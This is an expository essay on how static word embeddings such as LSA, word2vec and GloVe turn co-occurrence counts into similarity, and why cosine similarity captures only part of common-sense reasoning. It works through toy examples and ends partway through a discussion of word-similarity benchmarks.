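# Word embeddings and common-sense reasoning: what similarity between words captures and what it misses

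## Background: what common-sense reasoning asks of a word representation

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Distributional semantics is the field that studies and models word meaning in this way. Word vectors became a standard tool of language technology in the 2010s, largely because the closeness of two vectors is a reasonably good measure of how similar two words are in meaning. Whether they can also support everyday reasoning about things like lemons, taxis and newspapers in the rain depends on what that reasoning requires.

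### Common-sense reasoning

Davis (2012), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, uses "common sense" to mean the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild has and the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) emphasizes use and counts an agent as having common sense if it can apply everyday, experiential knowledge to everyday, practical ends.

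Examples probably explain common-sense reasoning better than either definition. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. If a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person in his arms and you are told they are father and son, you don't need to ask which one is the father. *Repurposing of Resources* (2021) gives the sentence "John walked the baby round the park in the pram". Readers understand that John walked round the park, and none of them think the park is in the pram, although the grammar allows that reading.

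Nobody explicitly teaches children common sense. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, describes a project to write it out by hand, which had by then reached about a million general statements. For example, people don't eat while asleep, and you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives two lumps of peanut butter, but when a table is cut in half, neither half is a table. Lenat remarks that telling someone such a fact would probably confuse or insult them, and that even a children's encyclopedia is unlikely to print it, which is a problem for any method that learns from text.

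In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish common sense from "referenced" knowledge, which people get from books, schools and laws. For example, it is common sense that mountains are high, but referenced knowledge that Washington is the capital of the United States. They find that one of the two features that best separate the categories is whether a person could learn the fact from their own experience and observation. The boundary is blurry, but the distinction is useful because encyclopedias state referenced knowledge explicitly and mostly leave common sense unstated.

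Common-sense conclusions are also provisional. According to *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, they are rarely deductions and rest on the best information available. Lenat points out that the statement about noses and hearts fails during heart surgery. So a representation can support common sense without producing proofs. That looks encouraging for word vectors, since closeness between vectors is a matter of degree.

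### The distributional hypothesis

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings (Lenci, 2018, *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers have never seen. Suppose you read that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Because you have read similar things about spinach, chard and collard greens, you would guess correctly that ongchoi is a leafy green. It is also called water spinach in English.

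The hypothesis goes back to two linguists of the 1950s, though neither put it quite as their successors do. The American Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. A word's distribution is the sum of the surroundings in which it occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same surroundings, and Harris called them synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some surroundings, and Harris held that their difference in meaning corresponds roughly to this difference in surroundings. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, note that Harris never explicitly formulated the hypothesis and worked mainly on the sounds and forms of language. Harris also knew that meaning and distribution match only loosely. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, quote his 1951 remark that one can say "bumped into a pole"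 after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with an East European.

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", a line that writers on word vectors constantly quote. As Brunila and LaViolette show, Firth meant it to cover only one layer of meaning, the layer that comes from a word's collocations, the words it habitually occurs with. For the rest, Firth looked to what he called the context of situation, which includes who is present, what they are doing besides talking, and what objects are around them. Word vectors record which words occur together but leave out the situation, which much of common sense is about.

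The narrow version of the distributional hypothesis is only that similar words occur in similar contexts. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, prefers a broader version, that an expression's contexts carry information about its meaning, whatever that meaning includes. If only the narrow version holds, word vectors provide a kind of thesaurus, but common-sense reasoning needs something closer to the broader version.

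### Vectors, cosines and sentence probabilities

The simplest word vector is a row of counts showing how often a word occurs near other words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice, so its vector for those three context words is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "strawberry" is (60, 0, 0), and the vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670). A full vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero.

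To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of sheer frequency. Wikipedia has far more pie near "cherry" than near "strawberry", but the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and their cosine on these three counts is above 0.99. The cosine of "cherry" and "digital" is about 0.02. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. (Where vectors contain negative numbers, the cosine can fall as low as −1.)

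Working systems such as LSA, word2vec and GloVe compress the information about each word's contexts into a few hundred numbers. In a row of counts, every entry has an obvious meaning, such as the number of times the word appeared near "pie". The shorter vectors have no entry where a reader could look up yellowness, and Lenci observes that it is usually difficult or impossible to give any single number in them a clear meaning.

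All of these vectors are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. "Mouse", for example, has one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. A language model can instead compute a contextual vector for each occurrence of a word, so "mouse" has different vectors in a sentence about eating cheese and a sentence about replacing a battery.

A language model, in turn, is a neural network trained to predict words from their context. Given "the mouse ate the", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, with "cheese" presumably high and "parliament" low. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence, each word given the words before it, yields a probability for the whole:

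P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Unlike a cosine, which compares two words, this number applies to a whole sentence. It is therefore a natural candidate for questions about events, since describing an event takes a sentence.

### Lemon, lime, juice and taxi

In everyday speech "related" covers several things that reasoning has to keep apart.

A lemon is similar to a lime. Both are sour citrus fruits of roughly the same size, and a cook who runs out of one will use the other. Similarity in this sense means closeness in kind, based on shared properties.

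A lemon is not similar to juice, since one is a fruit and the other a drink, but the two are associated because they appear together in kitchens and in sentences. Many authors call this association relatedness. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of coffee and cup, which share practically no features but are both part of the everyday event of drinking coffee. In Lenci's example, a car is similar to a van but only associated with its driver.

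Lemons and taxis are different kinds of thing and seldom appear in the same scene, but ripe lemons are yellow, and so are taxis in many cities. Someone who relied on similarity to choose something the same colour as a lemon would pick a lime, even though limes are usually not yellow.

Relations are links that can be named. Juice comes from a lemon, peel is part of a lemon, and a lemon is a kind of fruit. A relation specifies how two things are linked, which association does not. This difference matters when drawing conclusions. Lenci points out that if John has a dog, it follows that he has an animal but not that he has a cat, though "animal" and "cat" are both natural neighbours of "dog". Most relations also have a direction, since every lemon is a fruit but not every fruit is a lemon. The cosine has no direction, because cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u). Emerson makes the related point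 that in a vector space it is unclear what would make one vector more general than another.

### Three questions for any representation

These distinctions suggest three questions about any representation of word meaning, whether it is a set of word vectors, a database of facts or a language model.

Common-sense reasoning can require identifying a property that two things share, such as colour for a lemon and a taxi, or perhaps the ability to hurt you for a wasp and a bread knife. Which property matters depends on the purpose, and a single score for overall similarity does not identify it.

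Common-sense reasoning involves finding how two concepts are connected, even when they are far apart. Here, concepts are far apart when their words seldom share contexts, so that their vectors have a cosine near zero. Most people have little occasion to mention a lemon and an old copper coin together, yet lemon juice will clean the coin, because a lemon contains acid, acid dissolves tarnish, and tarnish forms on copper. Each step is a named relation, and the chain of relations connects the two concepts. Jurafsky and Martin give "hole" and "agreement" as a pair with scarcely anything in common. A cosine near zero is consistent with both pairs, but only the lemon and the coin are connected by a short chain of relations.

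Common-sense reasoning requires judging whether an event is possible, which is different from judging how typical it is. A taxi full of lemons is unusual but possible, while a lemon full of taxis is impossible. Judging possibility often means judging what an object allows a given body to do with it, which psychologists call an affordance. For example, someone caught in the rain can hold a newspaper over their face because it is wide enough to cover the face and light enough to lift, whether or not anyone has ever written about doing so. Presumably very few people had written about the polyester salad before Davis and Marcus did, but the reason to rule it out is what polyester is like.

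### What text might carry, and what a score leaves out

It is reasonable to expect vectors to help with all this, because people write about squeezing lemons, hailing taxis and complaining about the rain, and their sentences contain some information about how lemons, taxis and rain behave. For example, a reader who has placed ongchoi among the leafy greens will also suppose that it is green and that it wilts in a hot pan, though the three sentences mention neither property. The reader infers both from what spinach and chard are like. This is a common-sense inference, provisional and usually right, and it depends on finding similar words, which closeness between vectors makes possible.

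Text may still contain evidence of the facts that Lenat says go unprinted. Writers do not state that a person must be awake to eat, but they repeatedly describe breakfast as coming after waking, and that pattern could convey the fact.

One objection to relying on word similarity for common-sense reasoning is that a cosine is a single number, which measures how close two words are but not how they are related. Lenci lists the words closest to "car" in one set of vectors, and the ten nearest include "truck" (another vehicle), "garage" (a place to keep a car), "windshield" (a part of a car) and "driver" (the person who operates it). The list doesn't label these relations, so readers have to supply them from what they already know about cars. Similarly, the nearest word to "smart" is its opposite, "dumb".

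The text itself may also be unrepresentative, because writers tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual, which is known as reporting bias. Someone writing about a yellow lemon seldom mentions its colour, but would mention it if the lemon were blue. Colour may be especially affected by this bias. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. They know but cannot say, because people learn the word from red things and not from a definition. Whether text alone can give meaning is a long-running dispute. The narrower concern here is that text may rarely mention the one property that lemons share with taxis, their colour.

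Unusual events are hard to judge by word association, because words that often occur together can still make nonsense. Lenat gives a sentence in which Huck enjoys resting "his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock". Toes and socks often occur together, so a program that relied on association would miss the error, while a person sees at once that the writer meant "dock". The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words, but this ignores word order. Lenci notes that "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" then get the same vector. So do the taxi full of lemons and the lemon full of taxis. A language model can assign different probabilities to those two, since its probabilities depend on word order. But a low probability might mean that an event is impossible or only that people rarely write about it, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

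Many of these limitations belong to the similarity score more than to the vectors. Cosine similarity reduces two vectors, each with several hundred numbers, to a single number, so information missing from the score could still be in the vectors. Another method might recover a lemon's yellowness from its vector, even though no single entry represents it. The difference between the vectors for "lemon" and "juice" might capture how the two are related. The definition of a word vector neither guarantees nor rules out either possibility.

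## How LSA, word2vec and GloVe turn contexts into similarity

The vector for "lemon" can help answer a question about a lemon's colour only if the method that produced it preserved some information about that colour. The best-known static vectors come from LSA (latent semantic analysis), which psychologists took up in the 1990s, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). All three start from the same evidence, how often each word appears in each context, and use it in rather similar ways, although LSA is based on matrix algebra, word2vec is a small neural network and GloVe is a regression.

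### Lemon, lime and taxi by hand

Toy numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose someone goes through a small collection of text and counts how often "lemon", "lime" and "taxi" appear within a few words of "juice", "squeeze", "driver", "fare" and "yellow", with these (invented) results:

| | juice | squeeze | driver | fare | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
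| lime | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| taxi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

For lemon and lime, multiplying entry by entry and adding the products gives 8 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 92. The two vectors have lengths of about 10.2 and 9.2, so the cosine is 92 / (10.2 × 9.2), or about 0.98. Lemon and taxi overlap only in the last column, so the sum is 2 × 2 = 4 and the cosine is about 0.04.

The score is almost zero because the other four columns make the vectors longer without adding anything to the sum of products, which outweighs the one column where lemon and taxi match. Reporting bias isn't the cause here, since the text mentions the colour of lemons and taxis equally often. "Yellow" would have to appear ten times beside each word, more often than "juice" appears beside "lemon", before the cosine came near one half.

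Raw counts have another defect, which is that very common words dominate them. In ordinary English "lemon" appears near "the" far more often than near "squeeze", though "squeeze" is much more informative about lemons. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a context occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

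The toy table holds 46 co-occurrences, 16 of them in the row for lemon and 15 in the column for juice. If words and contexts were paired at random, lemon and juice would co-occur about 16 × 15 / 46 = 5.2 times. They co-occur 8 times, 1.53 times as often, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.53 is 0.62.

A pair that meets less often than chance gets a negative PMI, and a pair that never meets gets minus infinity, which is no use in a table. Researchers therefore often set all the negative values to zero and call the result positive PMI. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer an intuition for this: people easily think of snow as something that goes with Canada, but find it much harder to come up with things that don't, such as deserts. With positive PMI the toy table becomes:

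| | juice | squeeze | driver | fare | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| lime | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| taxi | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.44 |

The weighting makes colour count for more. "Yellow" used to have a quarter of the weight of "juice" in the lemon's vector, and now it has as much as "squeeze". The cosine between lemon and lime falls slightly, to about 0.83, while the cosine between lemon and taxi rises to about 0.11, which is still very low. Someone looking for an object the colour of a lemon would read only the last column, but the cosine always sums over all of them.

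### LSA: compressing a table of words and passages

Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, asked how children learn words so quickly. A typical American seventh grader gains 10 to 15 words a day, mostly through reading, yet the paragraphs she reads in a day should teach her fewer than three. She seems to be learning words she hasn't met that day. Their explanation was that each paragraph slightly adjusts her knowledge of many words, including ones that don't appear in it. To test whether text has enough structure for this to work, they used LSA, a technique originally developed for document search.

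They took a passage from each of 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students, 151 words long on average, and counted how often each of 60,768 words appeared in each passage. A context in LSA is therefore a whole passage, whereas in the toy table it was a neighbouring word. LSA then replaces each count with

ln(1 + count) / H(w), where H(w) = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in a given passage, and the sum runs over all passages. H, the word's entropy, is large for a word like "the", which appears throughout the encyclopedia, and small for a word that appears in only a few articles. Dividing by H therefore gives less weight to the words that are least informative about the passage they are in. Because of the logarithm, the tenth "lemon" in a passage adds much less than the first.

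LSA then uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to rewrite the table M as a product of three tables, M = U Σ Vᵀ. Each row of U belongs to a word and each row of V to a passage. The columns of both are artificial dimensions, which Σ ranks by how much of the variation in the original table they account for. LSA keeps only the top 300 or so, which gives every word a vector of about 300 numbers. Together, these dimensions produce the closest approximation to the original table that is possible with that many dimensions. Changing any one cell of the original table usually changes every number in every word's vector.

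Landauer and Dumais use a story to explain why throwing information away can help. Jack is on a hill estimating the distances between three houses, and Jill is plotting them from what he tells her by telephone. He puts house A 5 units from B and 5 from C, with 8 between B and C, which Jill can draw as a triangle. Then he mentions that all three houses stand on one straight road. The estimates can't all be right, since 5 and 5 don't make 8, and her best correction is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions has improved every distance at once. With words, the constraints come from shared neighbours. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom occur together, but both occur with cars, and the compressed table has to reflect that. "Semantic" and "carburetor" have no such shared neighbour.

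If we apply SVD to the toy table's raw counts and rebuild the table from two of the three dimensions, the lemon's count for "yellow" drops from 2 to about 1.1 and the lime's rises from 0 to about 1.0. Their other counts are so similar that the closest two-dimensional approximation gives them nearly the same colour, and their cosine rises from 0.98 to above 0.99. Raising the lime's count is a mistake, because most limes are green. SVD would make the same change if the zero were an accident of a small sample, in which case it would be a correction.

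### The synonym test

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and the test-taker picks the alternative closest in meaning. LSA's answer was the alternative with the highest cosine with the given word. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%, which includes a quarter mark, the average for a random guess, for each of six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia text. Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. LSA's cosines for the wrong answers also had a correlation of 0.44 with how often students chose them.

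Compressing the data to around 300 dimensions, which worked best, roughly tripled this score. Corrected for guessing, the score was 52.5% at that size, 16% with no compression and 13% with two or three dimensions. Landauer and Dumais estimated that LSA also improved with each paragraph of text at about the rate schoolchildren do, mostly through indirect inference.

This is an impressive result for a program that ignores word order and has no visual input, but synonym questions test what such vectors do best. Answering one requires knowing which of four words is most similar to a given word, but not what that word refers to. Landauer and Dumais state that they were simulating knowledge of how similar words are, not knowledge of what they refer to.

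Landauer and Dumais's cautious reading is that patterns of usage contain a substantial part of the information needed for a vocabulary test. Their bolder reading is that LSA's mechanism is a candidate theory of how people acquire knowledge of every kind. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, quote a passage in which Landauer and Dumais imagine adding pictures, some with rabbits and some without, as columns of the table. If "a handful" of cells in the rows for "rabbit" and "hare" were filled in, they argue, LSA would easily learn which pictures the words go with. If a handful is enough, then most of what a person knows about the things words refer to could come from words alone, with perception needed only to connect that knowledge to the world at a few points.

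The synonym test provides no evidence for or against that claim, and the toy lime is a reason to doubt it. The structure derived from words may be wrong exactly where nobody thought to add a picture.

### word2vec: telling real neighbours from random ones

LSA builds its whole table before it computes anything. word2vec never builds a table. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe a program that moves through a text one word at a time and adjusts vectors as it goes, fast enough to handle more than 100 billion words in a day on a single machine. In the version called skip-gram, the task is to predict the words around the current one. The aim is to make this average as large as possible:

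(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

T is the length of the text, and j runs over the positions just before and after position t, perhaps five on each side. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the current word and v′ for when it is a neighbour, and the probability of a neighbour o given a current word i is

p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · vᵢ)

The dot means the sum of entry-by-entry products, which is also the numerator of the cosine formula. The denominator of the probability formula is hard to compute because it sums over the whole vocabulary, from a hundred thousand to ten million words, and changes at every training step.

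Mikolov and colleagues avoid this sum with a trick they call negative sampling. The program no longer predicts which word comes next to the current one. It only has to tell real pairs from made-up ones. For each real pair of a word w and a neighbour c, it draws k random words n₁ … nₖ and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into something between 0 and 1, readable as the probability that a pair is real. Goldberg, in *word embeddings what, how and whither*, illustrates this with the phrase "a cow or heifer close to calving". The program changes the vectors so that "heifer" has larger products with "cow", "close" and "calving". Then it puts a random word in place of "heifer", giving "a cow or comet close to calving", and pushes the products for "comet" down. (Goldberg swaps the central word, while the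 formula swaps the neighbours, but the idea is the same.) After enough text, words that share many neighbours should end up pointing in similar directions, because each of them needs large products with the same set of context vectors. Levy and Goldberg find this intuitive but know of no formal proof that it must happen. When training ends, word2vec discards the context vectors and keeps the others.

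A few word2vec settings have a larger effect than one might expect. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair work well for small collections of text, and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. They also thin out common words before training, deleting each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. This makes training several times faster and improves the vectors of rare words.

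### The PMI table inside word2vec

word2vec looked like a new kind of thing, a neural network that learned by prediction where older methods had counted. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that it was counting in disguise. Their argument is short enough to give in full.

Take one word w and one context c, and write x for the product of their vectors. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the totals for the word and the context, and |D| the number of pairs in the text. Over the whole of training, this pair contributes

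#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × [#(w) × #(c) / |D|] × log σ(−x)

The first part comes from the real occurrences. The second comes from the random draws, and the quantity in square brackets is the number of times w and c would meet by chance, the 5.2 of the toy example. Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = #(w, c) / (k × chance count), and taking logarithms gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So the ideal word2vec vectors are ones whose products reproduce the PMI table, with the same constant subtracted from every cell. Multiplying a table of word vectors by a table of context vectors to reproduce a third table is called factorisation, and SVD does it too. (Drawing the random words by the 3/4 power changes the PMI formula slightly, and Levy and Goldberg leave that aside.)

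The result holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its ideal value independently of the rest. With only a few hundred numbers per word, some products must be wrong, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. On English Wikipedia, with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec's objective was 31.4% from its optimum with 100 dimensions and 7.4% with 1,000. Vectors they made by applying SVD directly to a shifted table of positive PMI matched human ratings of word pairs at least as well as word2vec's did. word2vec did better on analogy questions, perhaps because it gives more weight to frequent pairs. Lenci reports more broadly that the older counting methods perform about as well as the neural ones when their settings are carefully tuned. Goldberg likewise describes word embeddings as the old distributional similarity in a new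 form.

For common sense, this means that learning by prediction gave word2vec no information that a table of co-occurrences lacks. What the small table shows about the lemon and the taxi should broadly hold for the vocabulary of 692,000 words that Mikolov and colleagues trained on a billion words of news.

### GloVe: fitting the logarithms of the counts

In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) went back to an explicit table of counts, but asked what properties vectors need for the differences between them to be meaningful. In their example, from a collection of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither. The separate probabilities are hard to interpret because they are all tiny and "water" has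 the largest by far. In the ratios, words that don't distinguish ice from steam come out close to 1.

Ratios become differences when one takes logarithms. Pennington and colleagues therefore look for vectors whose products match the logarithms of the counts:

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w̃ⱼ is a separate context vector as in word2vec, and each b is a single number that soaks up how common a word is in general. The fit is a weighted least-squares regression. The program looks for the vectors and biases that minimise

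J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

with f(X) = (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and f(X) = 1 above that. A pair that occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that occurs ten times about 0.18, so flukes don't have much influence. Pairs that never occur get no weight at all. They make up 75 to 95% of the table, and GloVe simply skips them, whereas word2vec's random draws often land on such pairs and push their products down.

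GloVe's objective is also close to fitting PMI. If the biases equal the logarithms of the two words' overall frequencies, the vectors have to match PMI plus a constant, though nothing forces the biases to take exactly those values. Pennington and colleagues show that grouping identical word pairs in skip-gram's objective leads to the same kind of loss function with different weights.

The ice and steam example is more encouraging for common sense than cosine similarity because it isolates a particular way in which two things differ, being solid or being a gas. But this works because someone chose "solid" as the word to test. Testing "yellow" in the same way might show what lemons and taxis have in common, but someone would have to think of that word first.

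### Words that occur together and words that occur in like contexts

Günther and colleagues searched the 1,000 most cited articles that refer to Landauer and Dumais's paper for misleading descriptions of these models. They often found the claim that the scores measure how often two words occur together. Their counterexample is a table where "physician" appears near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine" 4, 5 and 3 times, and "doctor" appears near them 10, 10 and 7 times. "Physician" and "doctor" never appear near each other, but their cosine is 0.995. Günther and colleagues compare this to two drivers on your bus route whom you never see together but always see in the same bus at the same time of day, so you come to think of them as very similar.

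By contrast, "lemon" and "juice" occur together eight times in the toy table, but we can infer little about their cosine from that count. The cosine depends on the row for "juice", specifically on whether "juice" also appears near "squeeze" and "yellow".

The distinction is sound but less clear-cut in practice. LSA's columns are passages, so before the SVD two words can have similar rows only if they occur in the same passages. This is probably a large part of why the uncompressed table did so badly on synonyms, since, as Landauer and Dumais remark, a writer who uses "corpulent" tends not to use "overweight" as well. Compression lets LSA group words that occur with similar words, but its similarities still partly reflect which words occur together.

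When the contexts are neighbouring words, the kind of similarity captured depends on how many words on each side are counted. According to Lenci, a narrow window tends to group things of the same kind, such as violin and guitar, while a wide one tends to group things that are associated, such as violin and music. Goldberg gives an example from word2vec. When the contexts are the five words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, include "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "Snape", who are people at the school. When the contexts are grammatically linked words, they include "Sunnydale" and "Greendale", which are other fictional schools. The algorithm was the same both times, and Goldberg concludes that what goes into these programs matters far more than the mathematics.

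So a user can adjust the balance between similarity and association, but no setting picks out "the same colour" or "would also keep the rain off". The cosine gives every dimension a fixed and equal weight, and Landauer and Dumais thought it would be a small step to let attention or context vary the weights. That would be easy in the toy table, where one column is labelled "yellow", but it is much less obvious which weights to increase in a vector of 300 unlabelled numbers.

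### How far the defence goes

Günther and colleagues answer several other criticisms. They argue that one vector can hold several meanings of a word, since the 50 nearest neighbours of "mouse" fall into separate clusters for the computer device, the animal and the laboratory animal. They also argue that models trained on language can learn about the world, because language is largely about the world. Researchers have recovered the rough layout of cities on a map from the vectors of the cities' names, and have done the same for Middle-earth. Günther and colleagues say the models are trained on text alone for convenience, and that pictures or sounds could serve as contexts too. The cosine between two words is the same in both directions, but other measures computed from the same vectors are not. One of them rates Korea as very similar to China, but China as not very similar to Korea, which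 matches people's associations.

Their most interesting reply is that similarity between words can support inferences about facts nobody has written down. Suppose you learn that people make boxes for carrying pasta and curries out of something called polystyrene. You could infer that a polystyrene umbrella would work, even if no text mentions one, because "polystyrene" occurs in contexts like those of "plastic" and words for other waterproof materials. This is the same kind of inference as the one about ongchoi wilting in the pan, and it is a strength of the approach.

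The same inference made the toy lime yellow. In both cases, the inference gives a word a property of its neighbours. This works for polystyrene because materials used in similar ways tend to be alike in keeping water out, but it fails for the lime because fruits used in similar ways can differ in colour. The inference is only as reliable as the link between overall similarity and the property in question, and the cosine doesn't measure how strong that link is.

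Günther and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn a new concept from a single encounter, which is hard for models that average over many. They also note that the repairs belong to different models. One keeps word order, another adds pictures, and a third has dimensions a reader can label. They call for a single model that does all of this. Until someone builds it, a defender of word2vec can't cite all the repairs as if one model had them.

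### What gets lost on the way

All three methods lose information about word order. Günther and colleagues note that sorting the words of every article alphabetically would leave LSA's vectors unchanged. Word2vec and GloVe take into account which words are close by, but in their standard forms they treat neighbours on the left and right the same. Mikolov and colleagues call indifference to word order an inherent limitation of word representations.

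The table also omits who did what to whom, so "the taxi followed the bus" and "the bus followed the taxi" add the same pairs to it. Grammatical contexts recover some of this information because they distinguish "dog" as the object of "bite" from "dog" as its subject, but the standard versions of LSA, word2vec and GloVe don't use them.

These methods handle negation worse. "Lemons are not sweet" adds one to the count for "lemon" and "sweet", just as "lemons are sweet" would. The word "not" is also a context, but it occurs near almost every word, so PMI and entropy give it very little weight. word2vec deletes most occurrences of "not" before training starts. If "not" makes up one word in 200, the subsampling formula removes more than 95% of them. Any that remain are counted as just another neighbour of "lemon", with nothing to show that "not" cancels "sweet".

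Co-occurrence counts do not record how two words are related. "Squeeze the juice from a lemon" and "serve the juice with a slice of lemon" both add one to the cell for lemon and juice, although the lemon is the source of the juice in the first sentence and a garnish in the second. The vectors can preserve information about the relation only indirectly, through the other words that tend to appear nearby.

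Most pairs of words have cosines near zero. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, explain why. On a flat page, the angle between two random directions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees. On a globe, if one direction points to the pole, the other is more likely to point near the equator, at about a right angle to the first, because there is more room there. With hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the room is near the equator. In 300 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.06, so roughly two thirds of the pairs lie within about three degrees of a right angle. Word vectors aren't random, but Karlgren and Kanerva argue that most words are unrelated and sit at about this distance. An angle of 80 degrees is therefore rare enough to be worth noticing. Closer to 90, the program still returns a precise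 figure for pairs like "dodecahedron" and "chilly", though Karlgren and Kanerva think it should return no answer.

The lemon and the old copper coin are in the same region, and whether their cosine is 0.02 or 0.05 is no evidence either way about acid and tarnish. Linking them through intermediate words doesn't help, because closeness doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. In Karlgren and Kanerva's example, "glass" is noticeably close to both "gin" and "silicate", but "gin" and "silicate" are unrelated. If two words each lie 70 degrees from a third, the angle between them can be anything from 0 to 140 degrees. So "lemon" may well be close to "acid", and "acid" to "tarnish", without the lemon being close to the coin.

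## What word-similarity benchmarks measure

In the toy table, lemon and lime had a cosine of 0.98, which seems about right, but that is one impression of one pair. For firmer evidence, researchers compare cosines with many people's similarity ratings for hundreds or thousands of word pairs. A set of word pairs with these ratings is called a word-similarity benchmark. Much of the evidence that words with close vectors are similar comes from these benchmarks, so it matters what the raters took "similar" to mean.

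### From ratings to a score

Raters give each pair a number, and researchers average the numbers. A program then computes the cosine of each pair and sorts the pairs twice, once by average rating and once by cosine. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how far the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's places in the two orders. The formula assumes no ties. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and opposite orders give −1.

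*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) lists five word pairs with their average ratings out of 10: money and cash (9.15), love and sex (6.77), lad and brother (4.46), development and issue (3.97), and stock and jaguar (0.92). Suppose a model's cosines give the same order, except that development and issue come ahead of lad and brother. Two pairs are then one place off, so Σ d² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only the order of the cosines matters, so the model would still get 0.9 if all five lay between 0.30 and 0.35.

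### RG-65, WordSim-353 and MEN

The oldest of these benchmarks, RG-65, dates from 1965. Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough had 15 people rate 65 word pairs for similarity of meaning to test the distributional hypothesis. They found that pairs whose words appeared in more similar contexts tended to get higher ratings.

Lev Finkelstein and colleagues published WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs, mostly nouns, in 2002. The instructions call the rating a similarity score, but the scale runs from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10 for "very closely related", and raters seem to have judged relatedness. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) point out that coffee and cup got 6.8, more than car and train. Cars and trains both have wheels and windows and carry people, while coffee and cups are only associated. Movie and theater, another associated pair, got 7.7. A model whose vectors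 correctly place coffee far from cup therefore gets a lower score on the benchmark.

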